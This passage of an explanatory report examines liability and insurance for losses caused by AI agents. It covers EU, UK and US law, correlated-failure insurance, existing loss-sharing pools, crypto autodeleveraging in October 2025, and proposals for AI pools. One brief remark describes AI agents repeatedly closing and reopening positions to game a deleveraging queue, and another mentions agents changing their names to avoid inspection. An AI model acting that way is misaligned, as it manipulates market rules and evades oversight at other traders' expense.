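Dividing the loss could still deter a crash. An operator that gains $1 million by selling but expects to owe $2 million would rather hold back. Two operators could safely sell, but a third would cause the crash and owe $3.3 million. This works only if agents can tell how many others are selling. It would also discourage people with good reasons to sell, such as needing the money for a house.

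### Current law on agents' harms

The EU, Britain and the United States all lack a general rule that makes operators repay losses when lawful actions combine to cause harm. Reed and colleagues point out that even liability for a human agent or a machine depends on what the user could foresee and what precautions they took.

The EU has gone furthest on defective software. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's summary, the new rules cover AI, make it easier for victims to prove their case, and apply to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable even if they were not at fault, and the legal blog Inside Privacy notes that people can now claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount. But purely financial loss is not by itself grounds for a claim. An investor whose agent sold at the market's low would have to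 sue for breach of contract or for fault under national law, and the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves both options in place. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims over AI.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement in July on how the law of England and Wales treats AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce concluded no special AI regime is necessary. When the draft appeared, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, Out-Law, explained that an AI system can't be liable because it has no legal personality. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee. The statement does not bind judges, but they have relied on the taskforce's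 earlier work. Consumers may expect more protection than they have. Mills found that about 26% of UK adults trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, but few knew that the formal routes to compensation would not apply.

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI agents, so state law on contracts, negligence and defective products mostly applies. Almost every state recognises contracts that automated agents make without human review. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, lists a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. In 2024 a judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. That theory helps an identifiable person whom one supplier's product has treated badly, but it would do little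 for the victims of a market crash.

Courts in both countries are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss to people who had no contract with the defendant. In an English case from 1972, a contractor cut a power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered £768 for the metal in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 in profit it lost because it couldn't melt more metal during the power cut. Most investors who lose money in a crash have purely financial losses like that lost £1,767.

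### Why simultaneous failures are hard to insure

An insurer can pay an operator for its own losses without deciding who was at fault. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each to an operator with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It will pay out $10 million a year on average, whether the losses are independent or simultaneous.

An insurer might cover 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of a failure that leads to a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer would receive between 4 and 16 claims in about 96% of years, and $20 million would cover all claims in more than 99.8% of years. If all 1,000 agents depend on one model and can only fail together, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

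The insurer must have that money available, and investors who supply it will want a return for the risk. This example assumes 5% a year, on top of the interest the money earns. In the independent case the insurer collects $10 million to cover average losses and needs another $10 million from investors, which adds $500 to each policy. In the simultaneous case it needs $990 million from investors, which adds $49,500. The price of a policy rises from $10,500 to $59,500, although the operator's expected loss is still $10,000.

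Saving up the premiums would not solve this. At $10 million a year, the fund would take a century to reach $1 billion, and the failure has a 63% chance of coming first. Selling policies in more countries would not help much either. A faulty model update could reach Florida and Japan within minutes, whereas a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake rarely happen in the same week.

Real AI agents fall somewhere between these extremes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of model deployments. More encouragingly, it also reports that most companies that build on these models keep another provider's model on standby, and that developers repair flaws quickly. Claims could also rise together because one court ruling can make thousands of policyholders liable at once. The paper's lead author works for a company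 that insures AI agents, and so has an interest in persuading readers that the risk is serious and insurable.

### What insurers exclude and what they now cover

Most insurance policies were written before AI agents existed and don't mention them, so they may cover agents' mistakes by accident. Trout and colleagues say that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to the early 2000s, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that nobody had priced. In its example, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could turn one faulty item into thousands of identical claims.

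In January 2026 the company that drafts standard American insurance forms introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. One removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition would include most AI agents. The insurer Berkley had already gone further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes, according to Carrier Management (2026).

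Insurers don't have to use these forms. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But some in the industry are discussing exclusions for two cases that matter a great deal here: a single model causing losses at many organisations, and an agent working as designed and making a costly decision, as every agent did in the invented bank run.

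Munich Re, AXA XL and the start-up Armilla AI sell policies specifically for AI risks, such as false outputs or a model that performs worse than promised. Trout and colleagues describe separate AI policies as expensive and often narrow. They put the highest limits at $50 million and say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage.

Even when a policy clearly covers agents, the insurer and the policyholder can disagree about how much it should pay. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per event, and one bad data source causes an agent to make 50 wrong payments of $100,000 each. The insurer pays $1 million if the payments count as one event, and $5 million if they count as 50. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers fought a similar dispute, worth billions of dollars, over whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers was one event or two.

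### Four pools that already exist

Other industries with rare and very large losses have set up pools, in which many participants pay for a failure at one of them.

| Pool | Who contributes | When | Up to what limit | Who pays beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear liability | The plant's insurers, then all reactor owners | Premiums before an accident, shared payments after | About $500 million, then roughly $15 billion | Victims, unless Congress provides more |
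| International oil-spill funds | The shipowner's insurer, then companies that receive oil by sea | Mostly after a spill | Roughly $280 million, or $1 billion in some countries | Victims, who receive part of their claims |
| US deposit insurance | Banks | Before a failure, with extra charges after | $250,000 per depositor at each bank | Depositors, unless the government protects them |
| Clearing-house default fund | Member firms and the clearing house | Before a default, with top-ups after | The fund plus capped top-ups | The clearing house's owners, or traders whose gains it cuts |

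The nuclear scheme dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large plant buys about $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner must contribute to a second layer of cover, whoever was at fault. Since a 2023 inflation adjustment, the maximum contribution has been about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion for some 95 reactors, compared with the $13 billion or so that Trout and colleagues give. An owner pays at most about $25 million per reactor in any year, so victims of a very large accident could wait years for the full sum. No accident has yet required the second layer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the insurers' payments of about $71 million were enough.

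Reactor owners pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to monitor one another. Trout and colleagues credit a related insurer, owned jointly by the nuclear companies, with helping the industry regulate itself. Millions of AI agents that can move and change their names would be harder to inspect than 95 reactors.

Compensation for oil spills comes from both the shipowner and the companies that benefit from the shipping. The shipowner is liable up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. An international fund covers claims above that limit with money collected from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, expected claims so far exceeded the compensation available that the fund at first paid only 15% of each proven claim. A similar fund for AI agents could collect from companies that use many agents, even if they never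 operated the one that failed.

American banks pay premiums into a deposit insurance fund, and riskier banks pay more. The fund pays for bank failures and prevents some by discouraging runs. But at the invented bank, the American limit of $250,000 would protect only a quarter of each customer's $1 million. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the government protected all their depositors, although nobody had promised this beforehand. It recovered the estimated cost of $16.3 billion mainly from larger banks that had not failed.

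### The Nasdaq Clearing loss of 2018

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a contract and pays if either defaults. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts for himself, was a member of Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. In 2018 he bet heavily that the gap between German and Nordic power prices would narrow. On 10 September it widened about 17 times as much as on a typical day. Aas couldn't provide the extra collateral he owed, so the clearing house auctioned his positions to a small group of bidders.

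Aas's own collateral and contribution to the default fund covered the first losses, leaving €114 million. Nasdaq Clearing paid €7 million of that from its own capital, and the other members' default fund paid the remaining €107 million, about two-thirds of what it contained. A member with €3 million in the fund therefore lost about €2 million, even if it had never traded with Aas, and had to replace the money within days.

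Nasdaq Clearing set Aas's collateral but bore only 6% of the remaining loss. The members, who bore the other 94%, couldn't inspect his positions. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the clearing house 300 million kronor, about €30 million, for weaknesses in how it managed the risk. If the clearing house had known it would pay half of any such loss, it would have had a stronger reason to demand more collateral. The same applies to any company that runs a market for AI agents and sets their borrowing limits.

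### October 2025, when the winners paid

Cryptocurrency exchanges share losses through automatic deleveraging, which needs no regular contributions from traders. When losing traders can't pay and the exchange's insurance fund runs out, the exchange closes winning traders' positions and keeps part of their gains.

The rule applies to perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Each contract has one trader who gains when the price rises and another who gains when it falls. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) describes a trader who puts up $1,000 to buy $10,000 of a coin. If the coin costs $100, the trader has 100 coins and will have lost the full $1,000 when the price reaches $90. The exchange therefore tries to sell the position at $91. If the price drops straight to $88, the trader has lost $1,200, which is $200 more than the deposit.

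The trader on the other side has gained $1,200. Normally the exchange's insurance fund would supply the missing $200. If the fund is empty, the exchange can close both positions at $90, so the winner receives $1,000 instead of $1,200 and can't gain from any further fall.

On 10 October 2025 Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from that day's high, and a smaller coin, ATOM, briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on the exchange Binance, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the forced sales to 20:50 UTC. Within 24 hours exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of positions, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Traders lost much less than that, because the figure is the full size of the positions, most of which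 they had opened with borrowed money.

By 21:16, the exchange Hyperliquid had begun automatic deleveraging. In about 12 minutes it closed $2.1 billion of positions in 34,983 steps, affecting 19,337 accounts. Chitra estimates that losing traders had a shortfall of about $100 million, and that the exchange took $45 million to $52 million more profit from winning traders than it needed to cover that shortfall.

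Some of these winners may have been hedging coins they owned rather than betting that the price would fall. If the exchange closes their hedge, they may have to sell the coins at once to limit their losses, which pushes the price down further.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025), Binance also acknowledged technical problems and paid about $283 million to affected users. Two days later it announced another $300 million for customers whose positions it had forcibly closed, plus $100 million in cheap loans to institutions. Binance chose to do this while under heavy criticism. A smaller exchange might not have had the money, or a reputation worth spending that much to protect.

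### Fairer ways to divide the loss

Hyperliquid and most other exchanges rank winning traders by a formula that combines their profit with how much they have borrowed, and close the highest-ranked traders' positions first. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) reconstructs the first large round of closures in 18 of Hyperliquid's markets. Of the 12,378 positions the exchange reduced, it closed 12,333 completely, while other winners, some with similar positions, lost nothing.

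Schlegel and Mamageishvili then calculated what other rules would have done. Suppose two traders each hold a $100,000 position, one with $10,000 of their own money behind it and the other with $50,000, and the exchange must remove $50,000 in total. An equal-percentage rule cuts both positions to $75,000. A rule that cuts the most indebted positions first reduces the first trader's position to $50,000 and leaves the second trader's unchanged. They also tested compromises between these two rules.

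| Rule | Share of cuts that fell on the hardest-hit 10% of positions | Remaining positions that would breach collateral rules within a day | Extra unpaid losses at the day's worst prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid's ranking | 65.5% | 1.18% | $1.10 million |
| Most indebted first | 54.9% | 0.54% | None |
| One compromise | 32.8% | 0.56% | $0.16 million |
| Equal percentages | 10.0% | 1.40% | $1.32 million |

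The compromise spread the cuts much more evenly than Hyperliquid's ranking and left the exchange safer, almost as safe as under the rule that cuts the most indebted positions first. The calculation covers one day and assumes that traders did nothing afterwards, so the exact figures could differ in another crash. But Hyperliquid's ranking did worse than the compromise on every measure in the table, which is fairly strong evidence that it was a poor choice.

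The ranking is also easy to manipulate. A trader who closes a profitable position and immediately reopens it has the same position but no unrealised profit, and so moves down the queue. People seldom do this, but an AI agent could do it every few minutes. Schlegel and Mamageishvili therefore exclude the original purchase price from their rules.

None of the rules makes the loss disappear. Chitra proved that, under certain assumptions, no rule can keep an exchange solvent, protect its revenue and treat traders fairly all at once. Automatic deleveraging also creates moral hazard, because traders can take bigger risks if others will cover part of their losses. Customers may also leave. After the October crash, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid fell by nearly half and stayed there through November, while Binance's recovered. Some traders blamed the deleveraging, but this comparison can't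 prove that it caused the drop.

### Proposals for AI pools

Most proposals for AI pools concern the few companies that build the most advanced models. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making these developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Only these developers would be liable to victims, so victims would have one clear party to sue, but operators would have less incentive to prevent losses. Operators decide how much money an agent can move or borrow, and in a bank run or a market crash, those decisions may matter more than the model.

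*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for a mutual, an insurer that AI developers would own together. Their engineers could take turns working for it, as happens in the nuclear industry. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could also share whatever a bankrupt competitor couldn't pay. With so few members, a mutual would not spread losses widely. If three developers of equal size shared a $30 billion loss, each would still owe $10 billion. A mutual would be more useful for giving each developer a reason to check its competitors' safety, if they were willing to open their systems to one another.

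Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and propose a government backstop for larger losses, as does *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Their main argument draws on the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, grounding airlines and stopping construction projects until the government stepped in. Promising cover in advance could prevent a similar panic over AI, and the government could demand safety measures or premiums in return. Without such conditions, taxpayers would subsidise risk. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the later US terrorism backstop, which they call a straight subsidy, has encouraged carelessness.

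### Would a pool for operators work?

A pool for operators would need far more members than these schemes, and its members would differ much more from one another. Suppose an operator has a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. Spending $3,000 on testing would halve that chance and save $5,000 on average. If a pool covers the whole loss for a flat fee, the operator gains nothing from the tests and will skip them. If the operator had to bear 20% of its own losses, the tests would still save it only $1,000. It would have to bear 60% before the tests paid for themselves, and the pool would then offer little protection. A $5,000 discount on the fee for operators that can prove they ran the tests would work better.

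Moral hazard is a smaller problem for collective harms, because operators have little reason to prevent them even without a pool. But the people the pool compensates might become less careful. If it repaid everyone whose shares sold automatically at the bottom of a crash, more investors would use automatic sales, and the next crash could be deeper.

A flat fee would also make careful operators pay for careless ones. If half the members have a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1 million loss and half have a 2% chance, a flat fee that covers expected losses is $12,500 a year. Careful members would pay $7,500 more than their own expected losses, and many would leave. The fee would then rise towards $20,000. Compulsory membership would keep careful members in the pool, but they would still pay the extra $7,500.

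Fees could instead vary with risk, like the charges described earlier, if the pool could measure that risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of what agents do, and *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests lower premiums for systems with particular safeguards. A pool could use such records to identify an agent that often exceeds its spending limit, but they are less useful for predicting a crash that depends on how thousands of other operators' agents behave.

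A pool that pays without proof of fault still has to verify losses. Suppose it refunds investors who sold during a crash the difference between their sale price and the closing price. Someone who sold $10,000 of shares at 10% below the close would claim about $1,100. But if that person bought the shares back a minute later at the same low price, they lost almost nothing. The pool's administrators would need records of both trades, possibly from different brokers. They would also have to decide whether to pay someone who would have sold that afternoon anyway. A fixed formula would settle most claims cheaply but result in some unfair payments.

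The pool must also decide who pays for harm caused by unregistered agents. If they cause a fifth of the harm and contribute nothing, members' fees must rise by 25% to cover it. In Britain, motor insurers pay a levy to compensate the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, and pass it on to insured drivers. Refusing claims for harm by unregistered agents would keep fees lower, but after a market crash with thousands of sellers, no victim could show which agents had caused their loss. Exchanges and banks could instead collect a small contribution on every transaction, including those of unregistered agents. People who trade without an agent would then pay as well, unless the exchange could distinguish their trades from those of agents.
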